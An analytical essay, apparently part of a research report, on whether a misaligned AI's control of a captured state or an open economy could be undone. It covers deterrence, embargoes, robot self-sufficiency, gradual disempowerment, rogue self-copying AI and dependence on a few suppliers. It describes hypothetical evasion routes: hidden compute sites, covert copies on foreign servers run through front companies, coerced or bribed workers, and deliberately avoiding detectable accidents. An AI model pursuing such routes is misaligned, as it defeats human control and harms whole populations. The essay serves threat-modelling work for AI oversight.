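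Since each country can do this to the others, none can expect to win by racing ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and they think the leading AI states are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and build large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

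Even if they are right, much of their argument does not apply to a captured state. The saboteurs they describe want to interrupt the training of a leading model, which is the work that most needs large, visible sites, and a delay of some months may be enough. Outsiders trying to reverse a capture would have to stop a model that already exists and can run on far less hardware at many more sites. They would also have to keep it stopped until people had taken over from it.

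The threat also works differently once the AI is in charge, because the AI can't meet a demand for reversal without giving up control. A human ruler who learns that rivals may wreck a training run can cancel it and stay in office. Deterrence might still keep the AI from training a stronger successor. That would greatly benefit neighboring states, but the population would remain under the AI's rule.

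Jason Ross Arnold (2025) also questions the original argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, arguing that governments may not see enough of each other's progress to know when to act. Governments that count chips and watch data centers could miss an advance in algorithms, and a government that misread the signs might attack a harmless project. A captured state is even harder to observe if it uses hidden sites. Satellites can find a campus that uses hundreds of megawatts, but they have little chance of picking out three servers in an office basement.

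David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A deterrent needs a line that both sides can recognize and that comes early enough for rivals to respond. Capture has no such line, because outsiders may be unable to tell when a ruler stopped making the decisions. The dispute over Mojtaba Khamenei illustrates this difficulty with an ordinary human government.

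Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction discourages attack because the victim can still retaliate. Under MAIM, governments would have to attack first, perhaps on another nuclear power's territory, and hope that the other side did not treat this as the start of a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines. That seems reasonable for a government deciding whether to start a risky project, but it is less reassuring for one deciding whether to bomb a country that an AI may control.

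Retaliation need not be nuclear, and it could hit the outsiders' own AI. *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (Fortune, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rezaei threatened to attack such targets in the region if the war escalated sharply. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that in late November he told CNN that attacks on data centers with American links could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century." That is a boast meant to deter Washington, and nothing so far shows that Iran could do that much damage. But the March strikes had already disabled several sites at once, and American companies have been building many more within range.

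A captured state with missiles and drones could make the same threat, and it might suffer less damage than its opponents if both sides struck. It could have moved what it needed most to small, scattered sites before the first strike, while its opponents' economies still depended on large data centers in known locations.

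## Whether the AI could do without imports before shortages take effect

Outsiders who decide against an attack can keep an embargo in place and wait. While they wait, the AI will try to make at home what it used to buy abroad. The outcome depends on how long shortages take to push the AI below what it needs to rule (S), and on how long the AI takes to replace its imports (R). The AI may also have a head start (H), from the day it begins to prepare until the day the embargo begins. It escapes if:

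R < H + S

The table applies this to the example of a state with 100,000 chips and gives the AI a head start of one year.

| Rate of loss (λ) | Chips needed to rule | H + S | If R is 5 years | If R is 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 50,000 | 3 years | AI runs short | AI runs short |
| 0.33 | 10,000 | 8 years | AI escapes | AI runs short |
| 0.09 | 50,000 | 9 years | AI escapes | AI runs short |
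| 0.09 | 10,000 | 27 years | AI escapes | AI escapes |

The evidence for a rate of 0.33 is weak, so the lower two rows deserve more weight. In those rows, an AI that needs half its chips escapes the shortages if it can replace its imports in five years, but not if it takes 15. An AI that can rule with a tenth of its chips escapes them either way. Each year the capture goes unnoticed helps the AI as much as an extra year of reserves.

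The AI would have a separate deadline for replacing each import it can't do without. A country whose power stations burn its own coal wouldn't need to replace imported fuel for them, while one that burns imported oil might have a year or less to find a replacement.

The AI wouldn't need many new chips. If it can rule with 10,000, it has to replace about 900 a year at λ = 0.09. A silicon wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, so 30 wafers would be enough even if half the processors were faulty. But a factory that makes 900 advanced chips needs almost every kind of machine, chemical and skill that a factory making a million needs, and the chips' memory would have to be made in a separate factory. Making so few chips would save material and electricity, but it wouldn't make production much easier.

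### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

The most direct public argument about R is the 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee over when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning able to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

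If Cotra's forecast means a 50 percent chance of self-sufficiency within ten years, with the same chance each year, the yearly chance is about 7 percent. An AI that had eight years before shortages took effect would have about a 43 percent chance of becoming self-sufficient in time. On Lee's forecast, the chance would be a few percent at most.

Neither forecast is about a single country under embargo. Cotra expects companies all over the world to automate chip factories, mines and power plants because it is profitable, whereas a captured state would have only its own industry and whatever it could steal. But its population would still be alive and able to work, so the AI would need much less than full self-sufficiency.

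The date of the capture also matters. If Cotra is right, the necessary robots and software might already exist when an AI took over a state in 2040, and R could be short from the start. But the same embargo might work as well in 2040 as in 2026 if Lee is right.

Outsiders may not be able to tell when the AI can do without imports. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

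### Hands, breakdowns and unwritten knowledge

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects that the robots' software is a bigger problem than their bodies. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so better software could put many bodies to use at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers may lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, which would leave AI without data to learn from. The usual reply is that other sensors might make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars.

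Lee also points out that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines around them, for example with bigger knobs. An AI that controlled a whole country could order such changes, but it would have to rebuild factories while short of parts.

Lee's second worry is repair. A robot isn't worth buying if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Starship's delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere when Lee saw them six years earlier, but they still haven't. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

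Some of these obstacles are commercial and would matter less to an AI that ran a state, since it wouldn't need a profit margin or a permit. Breakdowns would still take up labor, though. Suppose that a robot runs for 160 hours and then takes a technician 16 hours to fix. A technician working 40 hours a week can keep two and a half of these robots going, for a total of 400 robot hours a week. That replaces ten laborers if the robots are as fast as people, but only one if they work at a tenth of the speed. In the slower case, the state needs one technician to replace one laborer, and it uses up spare parts as well.

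The disagreement about unwritten knowledge matters most for chips. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a given machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AI may be able to learn an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing it badly at first and experimenting.

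The first answer would be of little help to a captured state outside the main chipmaking countries. TSMC would have no reason to share an AI trained on its own secrets, so the misaligned AI would have to steal it. The second answer would help a captured state anywhere, but trial and error takes time. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, so experiments that depend on the finished chip are limited to four rounds a year, although the AI could test many variations in each.

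In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how machines might overcome these obstacles. She thinks AI is close to being able to do AI research without people, at least slowly. Within a few years, automated research might produce systems that need far less data to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. Such a breakthrough would probably come in a country with plenty of chips for research. Foreign governments might therefore have these systems years before the AI in the captured state did, unless its hackers could copy them.

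### Workers who follow an AI's instructions

An AI might replace its imports sooner by directing people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers could keep a population of AI systems running this way. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because much of the work is scattered. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a robot can't do the last 1 percent of the job, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

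Cotra guessed that AI depended on tens of millions of people in 2026, but nobody has made a proper count. She found it plausible that thousands could be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work.

If Lee's figure is right, most autocracies have too few people to make all the products of a modern civilization themselves. North Korea, for example, has about 26 million people, including children and pensioners. But an AI that wanted only to keep its data centers and police running could do without most of those products.

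*The industrial explosion*, a post on how AI could speed up physical production, suggests that AI directing workers across a whole economy could double their individual productivity, triple output through better-run organizations and double the number of manual workers. These multiply to 12, which the post rounds to about ten. The post suggests this could happen within a few years. In a police state, the AI could order clerks into factories, but frightened workers might not become twice as productive. Without that productivity gain, the estimate falls to about six. A country that makes six or ten times as many pumps and trucks still can't make advanced chips if it has no machines for printing them.

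An automated autocracy could punish anyone who refused, so Lee's hope that people wouldn't put up with this offers little protection there. It is less clear how compulsion would affect the quality of the work.

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea argued that threats can make people work harder but also make them anxious and resentful, which is bad for work that needs care. Slave owners who wanted careful work therefore relied more on rewards. Two examples from the 1940s fit this fairly well. The Soviet secret police held the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev prisoner while he designed the Tu-2 bomber, but prisoners in his design bureau lived much better than those in labor camps and could hope for release. In Germany, concentration camp prisoners helped build V-2 rockets in underground tunnels. About a third of the 60,000 people who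 passed through those camps died, and guards hanged prisoners they suspected of sabotage. The factory still produced thousands of rockets, with German civilians working alongside the prisoners.

So forced labor can produce advanced machines, but chipmaking is much less forgiving of small mistakes. An advanced chip goes through about 1,000 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining it, and the risks are independent, about 90 percent of chips survive:

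0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

If careless or hostile workers raise the risk of ruining a chip to 1 in 1,000 at each of about 1,000 manufacturing steps, only 37 percent of chips survive. At 1 in 200 per step, fewer than 1 percent do. The factory may not notice the damage until it tests the finished chips weeks later.

The AI would have an advantage over human overseers because it could watch every worker through a head-mounted camera and compare each movement with the instructions it had given. But it could recognize a bad repair only if it knew what a good one looked like. Lee thinks machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, leaving people to fix what goes wrong. An engineer who knew that a pump needed an unusual setting could choose not to mention it.

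The AI might get more out of essential workers by offering good food, safety for their families and a chance to emigrate later than by threatening them. It could have the resources to treat a few thousand of them very well. Cotra points out that once the number of essential people falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a great deal for an AI takeover. In a captured state, so few workers would be easier to guard and bribe, but the AI might lose a factory if a few dozen of them ran away.

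### What robots could do in late 2026

The best factory result comes from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, released on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model for turning what a robot sees and hears into movement. In tests on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots sorted loose metal brackets from bins into the right containers with a 96 percent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

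That shows a humanoid can do one repetitive job in a working car factory. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake about 66 percent of the time, and someone would have to correct the rest. The Chinese news site Ifeng called the test a proof of concept and noted that DeepMind hadn't disclosed how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The test also didn't cover repairing the robots or making the brackets.

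An earlier trial gives a better idea of speed. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) describes a humanoid on wheels that moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90 percent. A rate just above 90 percent could still mean a failure about every ten minutes. BMW Group says the humanoid at its Leipzig plant is meant "to support people, not replace them." A company has reasons to tell its workers that, but the statement fits Lee's expectation that robots will do most of a job and people will do the rest.

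Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a wider range of jobs, with each model controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model could practice each task five times and keep its notes and code before attempting the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

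The conveyor result is more relevant to factory work and the laundry result to repairs, where cables and hoses bend and parts are rarely exactly where they should be. The test also doesn't address Lee's worry about breakdowns, because a simulated robot's motors don't wear out.

Tests on real robots show that this is changing quickly. The robotics company XDOF had a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in the test before. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, a DeepMind robotics director had called true dexterity a distant goal in July. These results make that look somewhat less certain.

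The hardest tasks remain slow and expensive for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose model finished one in ten of a demanding set of real-robot tasks, with each success taking about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees. If the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten, at three minutes and $12 per success. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish only about a quarter. The faster projection is based on only three months of progress, and Playground evaluates robot models as a business.

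A blockaded AI would have to use its scarce chips for this work. At the late-2025 rental price of $2.10 an hour, $115 would buy about 55 hours on an H100. Fees also cover profit and other costs, so suppose each task actually takes 11 hours. Then 10,000 chips running day and night could finish about 22,000 of these tasks a day. If a person needed five minutes for each, about 230 people could do as many in an eight-hour shift. As of late 2026, a state short of chips would be much better off using people with earpieces, although a tenfold drop in cost would start to change that.

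Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the first GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds between movements and was far too large to run inside a robot. Robots that depended on such a model would stop when they lost their link to the data center, unless they also carried a smaller model. Network problems that could blind the AI's police might therefore also stop its factories.

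### How fast a robot economy could grow

Once robots can do nearly all physical work, they can build more robots and factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar figure for robot factories. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that even a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate, since some living things copy themselves in days.

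Turchin guesses that an AI could build a robot economy the size of the world's in about a year. A country with 1 percent of world manufacturing would need to double its output between six and seven times to reach that size. At the rates above, that would take almost seven years with one doubling a year, or about 20 months with one every three months. To finish within a year, the country would have to double its output every 55 days from the first day.

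Growth of this kind also doesn't supply missing industries. A country that doubles everything it makes but still can't make lithography machines has twice as many factories that need them. Robots may also have to be imported, since Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots have become good enough and looks at how long factories take to build and where the components would come from.

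An autocracy might have some advantage in replacing imports. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might do well in a rapid industrial expansion even if they were behind in AI. Shulman points out that China and Dubai already build whole cities very quickly, while some rich democracies restrict new homes and power plants. An AI that could clear a village in a week to make room for a factory would avoid years of planning disputes. It would save less time on a chip factory, because the equipment is harder to get than the land.

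### Help from across the border

The analysis so far depends on containment, the assumption that everything the AI needs, including whatever runs it, must come from inside the country. If the AI could get supplies from abroad or run there, it would not need to do without imports before shortages take effect.

The AI could keep trading with a government that refused to join the embargo. A captured state may have little to export by ship, but an AI can sell research, software or weapon designs over the Internet, which a naval blockade wouldn't stop. If the partner supplied chips in return, R would hardly matter. The AI would still depend on the partner, which could demand concessions or stop the trade. But to cut off the AI's supplies, outsiders would need the consent of a government that was profiting from the AI and whose officials might come to rely on its advice.

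Besides storing a backup copy on chips rented abroad through front companies, the AI could use them for research, such as designing simpler chips or training robots, and might keep the police system on its own chips. This would reduce the load on the old chips at home and speed up the work on replacing imports. Calculations based on the number of chips inside the country would then underestimate what the AI could do. Outsiders could cut the cables, but satellite links are harder to block, and if the front companies stayed hidden, work on the rented chips could continue without instructions from home.

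Copies outside the country would be the most serious breach, because they could survive a reversal and go on earning money, hacking the new government or looking for another ruler to advise. The AI would also have less to fear from an attack on its data centers, so threatening one would be less useful. But it would have some reason to avoid a world war, since its copies would depend on foreign power grids.

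A copy of the AI on a rented server in an open economy doesn't need its own chip factory or forced labor, because the company that owns the server replaces broken parts, pays for electricity and buys newer chips, perhaps without ever learning what it is running. An embargo that cut off that copy's hardware or electricity would also hurt the company's other customers.

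## Whether AI control spread across a pluralistic economy could be undone

Shortages are unlikely to weaken an AI that runs much of an open economy, because the companies that depend on it would keep it supplied. People would have to decide to take power back, and enough of them would have to be able to do it.

How hard it would be to undo AI control across a pluralistic economy depends partly on how the AI gained it. Organizations might hand over their decisions one at a time for good commercial reasons, or a misaligned AI might copy itself onto thousands of servers without anyone's permission.

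### Losing influence without a takeover

The best-known account of the commercial route is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. They don't assume that any AI plots to seize power, or that AI suddenly becomes far more capable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survive only if people pass them on.
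2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most of this work. Each organization then has a reason to replace them, and one that refuses falls behind its competitors.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. People can still vote and own property, but a strike or a tax revolt no longer hurts anyone powerful.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies with few workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and media made by AI can persuade the public that handing over more decisions is sensible.
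5. Eventually people can't reverse the process, because every institution they might use to do so has changed in the same way.

For the third step, Kulveit and his co-authors point to states funded mainly by oil, whose rulers collect little tax from citizens and have often given them little say in government. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated companies might treat its voters similarly.

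If AI control spread gradually across a pluralistic economy, there would be no single day when an AI took over and no single system to switch off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many AI systems and has no defining event. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, through how society uses AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still afford to live. A misaligned AI could also take advantage of this gradual change just by being useful and waiting.

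The fifth step matters most for reversal, and it has the least support. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers one explanation. Institutions delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside an AI, so people lose the skill of making decisions and eventually can't contest the AI's decisions. This is plausible for specialized work. A benefits office that hasn't assessed a claim by hand for 15 years may have nobody left who knows how. But people can relearn a skill, especially if the records and manuals survive, so losing it seems more likely to delay a reversal by years than to rule it out.

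Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to restore it, so even a long delay in restoring it would not be enough.

Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A hospital's staff might be unable to overrule the AI that assigns beds, while the national parliament could still ban that AI from every hospital. For the argument of Kulveit and colleagues to hold, the parliament would have to lose control as well.

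### Who would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct published criticism of the argument. Jedlička objects that in both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes the danger worse and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely, because people interpret what is happening to them and organize in response, as they have with earlier technologies.

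The expectation that AI will soon surpass people could, Jedlička argues, set off a political upheaval before any AI reaches that point, just as a bank with sound accounts can fail because its customers think it is failing. After such an upheaval, the path might branch or reverse.

The criticism shows that Kulveit and his co-authors need to explain why resistance would fail, but it leaves open whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička's own list of social forces includes people's attachment to AI systems and the tendency of early choices to become locked in, both of which would make reversal harder. Jedlička also calls the historical parallels "mainly heuristic."

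People on both sides of the debate have used the example of the British crown. The king still formally appoints the prime minister and signs every law but has almost no say in either, so formal power can become empty. However, English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688. If people lost power to AI the way kings lost it to parliaments, there would be open fights along the way, and the humans might win some of them.

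Another objection is economic. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that a small fraction would still own capital and collect the income from it. An owner who can dismiss an AI can reverse its control, even if everyone else remains powerless. But ownership helps only if the owners have reliable information. If the same AI model managed a company, audited its accounts and advised its shareholders, the shareholders could be very rich without knowing what the company was doing. The post itself grants that gradual disempowerment may be plausible if AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power.

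### How quickly open institutions correct a mistake

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme gives some idea of how this works. From 2016, the government used an automated system to claim back welfare payments. The system averaged people's annual income across two-week periods and compared the result with what they had reported for each period, so it billed many people with irregular earnings who owed nothing.

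Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, began ruling in 2017 that such debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, but it kept raising debts this way. It abandoned the method in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. So people who could say no brought the scheme down, but it took them three years. Robodebt was also a crude calculation that had no ability to resist being switched off, and officials could do so without disrupting anything else.

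A simple calculation shows why an open economy might be good at starting a correction and bad at finishing one. Suppose that 20 independent organizations use a misaligned AI, and that each has a 10 percent chance of discovering the problem in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If only one office in an autocracy could discover the misalignment, the chance of discovery would be 10 percent. But suppose the discovery becomes public and each of the 20 organizations then has a 90 percent chance of dropping the AI. The chance that all of them do is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. On average, two would keep it. How much this matters depends on which two they are. It would matter if they were the army and the company that ran the power grid.

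The 88 percent figure also rests on the assumption that the organizations look for problems independently. If they all relied on the same AI to check their systems, the chance that anyone noticed a problem could be much closer to 10 percent. Harari's point that an AI would have to get past courts, legislatures and the press depends on the same assumption.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition punishes companies that keep people in charge, but Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, argues that it might reward the cautious. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and expects AI to cause such accidents regularly. A company or country that adopted AI later but coped better with the damage could then overtake one that started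 earlier.

Whether a company would stop using a dangerous AI depends on who pays for the accidents it causes. Suppose an AI saves a company $10 million a year but has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $250 million. The expected cost is $12.5 million a year, so a company that pays for the whole accident is better off without the AI. If the company pays only a fifth and the public pays the rest, its expected cost falls to $2.5 million. It then gains $7.5 million a year on average from using the AI, while society as a whole loses $2.5 million.

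Companies do not seem well prepared. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Frequent small accidents might improve this by giving managers and regulators a reason to look more closely, but a misaligned AI that planned ahead would try not to cause any.

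### An AI that copies itself across the Internet

The other route to control is much faster. In the RAND paper on rogue AI, Vermeer assumes that such a system threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers. He examines three of the responses that one government might carry out alone, and finds that each has significant limitations and risks and that none is likely to be reliable.

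One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may be among the best-protected targets. The power grid, which people would need to keep fighting the AI, might be damaged more. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

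Shutting down the Internet is difficult because nobody runs it. The US government could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but many of those companies are outside the United States. It could more easily shut down the 13 root servers behind the Internet's address book, which translates names into numbers, because nine of the 12 organizations that operate them are based in the United States. Most lookups would then fail after about a day. However, an AI could still connect using the numbers, since only humans need the names.

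The Internet's physical network has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Traffic is concentrated, so disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it, though private links and satellites would carry some of the rest. Vermeer adds that an Internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected machine without using the Internet to coordinate.

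The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs. Some would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and others would find and delete its copies. Such programs are speculative, and their makers might lose control of them too.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to a narrow set of tools. He excludes local measures, such as cutting power to a data center or isolating part of a network, which he says would probably be better whenever people knew where to target them. He also excludes bargaining with the AI. If the AI still needed technicians, as today's systems do, its copies would run on machines that people repair and pay for, and those people could stop it if they knew which machines its copies were on.

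Players in the RAND exercise on a worldwide cyberattack, described by Smith and colleagues, also had trouble knowing what to target. In the scenario, the attack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and none of the players knew in the first round who was responsible.

The players could not settle on a response until they had decided who was behind the attack. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilize forces to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

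In the second round, set a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. This settled the argument about China but left the players with few options. They thought the government had little ability to shut down particular machines and would need the cooperation of their manufacturers, some of them foreign. In a summary of the results, Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

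The exercise provides little evidence about how hard it would be to identify a rogue AI, because the organizers wrote the uncertainty into the script. It is useful for showing how much else had to wait for that identification. In a gradual loss of control, there would be no attack to investigate, and officials might spend years disagreeing about whether anything had happened.

### How many suppliers there are

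If thousands of organizations each ran a different AI, switching off a misaligned one would cause relatively little disruption, but it would be practically impossible to switch off all of them. Real economies are more concentrated. In December 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic (40 percent), OpenAI (27 percent) and Google (21 percent) together accounted for 88 percent of business use of language models through programming interfaces, which let a company's software send requests to a model.

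Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the estimate leaves out a lot, including people who use chatbots directly. The general picture is still clear. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results, and they call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. These three shares alone give:

40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

That is about as concentrated as a market with three or four equal suppliers. A hospital and a bank with their own managers and lawyers may look independent but send their questions to the same model.

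Concentration makes a misaligned model easier to stop, because a government would need to reach one company instead of thousands of customers. In June 2026, for example, an American licensing order led Anthropic to disable two of its models for everyone. But Anthropic was willing to comply, the models did not resist, and customers could turn to its competitors.

The disruption from a shutdown depends heavily on how many suppliers are left. The table uses Menlo's shares to show how much the remaining suppliers would have to expand to replace everything that had stopped.

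| Models switched off | Share of use lost | Expansion needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Google's | 21 percent | 27 percent |
| OpenAI's | 27 percent | 37 percent |
| Anthropic's | 40 percent | 67 percent |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's | 67 percent | 203 percent |
| All three | 88 percent | 733 percent |

A supplier with spare chips might expand by 27 percent quickly, but none could expand by 733 percent, because the companies under suspicion would own the chips that had been running the other models. The government could seize those chips and run open-weight models on them, but it would need people who knew how. In the meantime, it would have to ration AI, and it might not know which customers needed it most.

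Market share is a poor guide to whether AI control could be undone. A supplier with 2 percent of the market could be running the software that balances the power grid, while a much larger supplier's AI might mostly write advertisements.

### A faulty update in July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 is the best-documented example of what can happen when many organizations rely on one supplier, though it did not involve a misaligned AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, including some at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

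CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but not those that had already crashed, because they could not go online to download a fix. Technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file. About 99 percent were working again ten days later.

A company that discovered its AI was misaligned could probably also stop it within hours. Undoing what the AI had already done would be harder. It might have written software, changed records, and sent instructions to other systems in thousands of places, and someone would have to check each of them. The CrowdStrike failure was easier to repair because everyone was looking for the same file, and nobody had hidden it.

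The outage also shows the value of having competitors. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, but Southwest, which had avoided the problem, flew more or less normally, so some of Delta's passengers could switch. They would have had no alternative airline if every carrier had used the same software in the same way.

### Replacing the AI or doing without it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks and his co-authors on deterrence by sabotage, warns of a more extreme kind of dependence, in which essential services become so entangled with AI that removing it would risk collapse. People might still have the legal right and the technical means to switch off the AI, but doing so could stop food deliveries and water pumps.

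If an economy is growing more dependent on a misaligned AI, waiting can make removal harder to justify. Suppose that removing the AI would at first do twice as much damage as leaving it in place. If the damage from removal grows by 30 percent a year as dependence deepens, and the harm from the AI grows by 20 percent, then after ten years removal would do more than four times as much damage as leaving the AI in place. A government would never find a good time to act. With the two growth rates swapped, removal would become worthwhile after about nine years. These numbers are invented, but whether removal ever becomes worthwhile depends on which harm grows faster, and nobody seems to have measured either rate.

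Reversing AI control would usually require people to give up only a particular AI, not AI altogether, which weakens the entanglement argument. A company using one supplier's model can often switch to another's after some testing, and the economy would remain as dependent on AI as before. By the definition used here, this would still count as a reversal if people could overrule the new model.

The replacement would have to be better aligned than the original, though. Developers use similar methods and often train on similar data, so other models might share the flaw that made the first one misaligned. A model would also be harder to replace if it had learned a great deal that nobody had written down, or if it managed the software needed to replace it. For example, a grid operator that had used the same AI for ten years might need that AI's help to remove it.

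Operators could find out much of this in advance. A hospital can run for a day on a rival model, or on paper, and see what fails. For this reason, the players in RAND's exercise wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure. Banks and power companies already rehearse the loss of a data center and could rehearse the loss of a model in much the same way, one service at a time. A closed state could order such drills too, but its ruler would have to want an honest report of the results.
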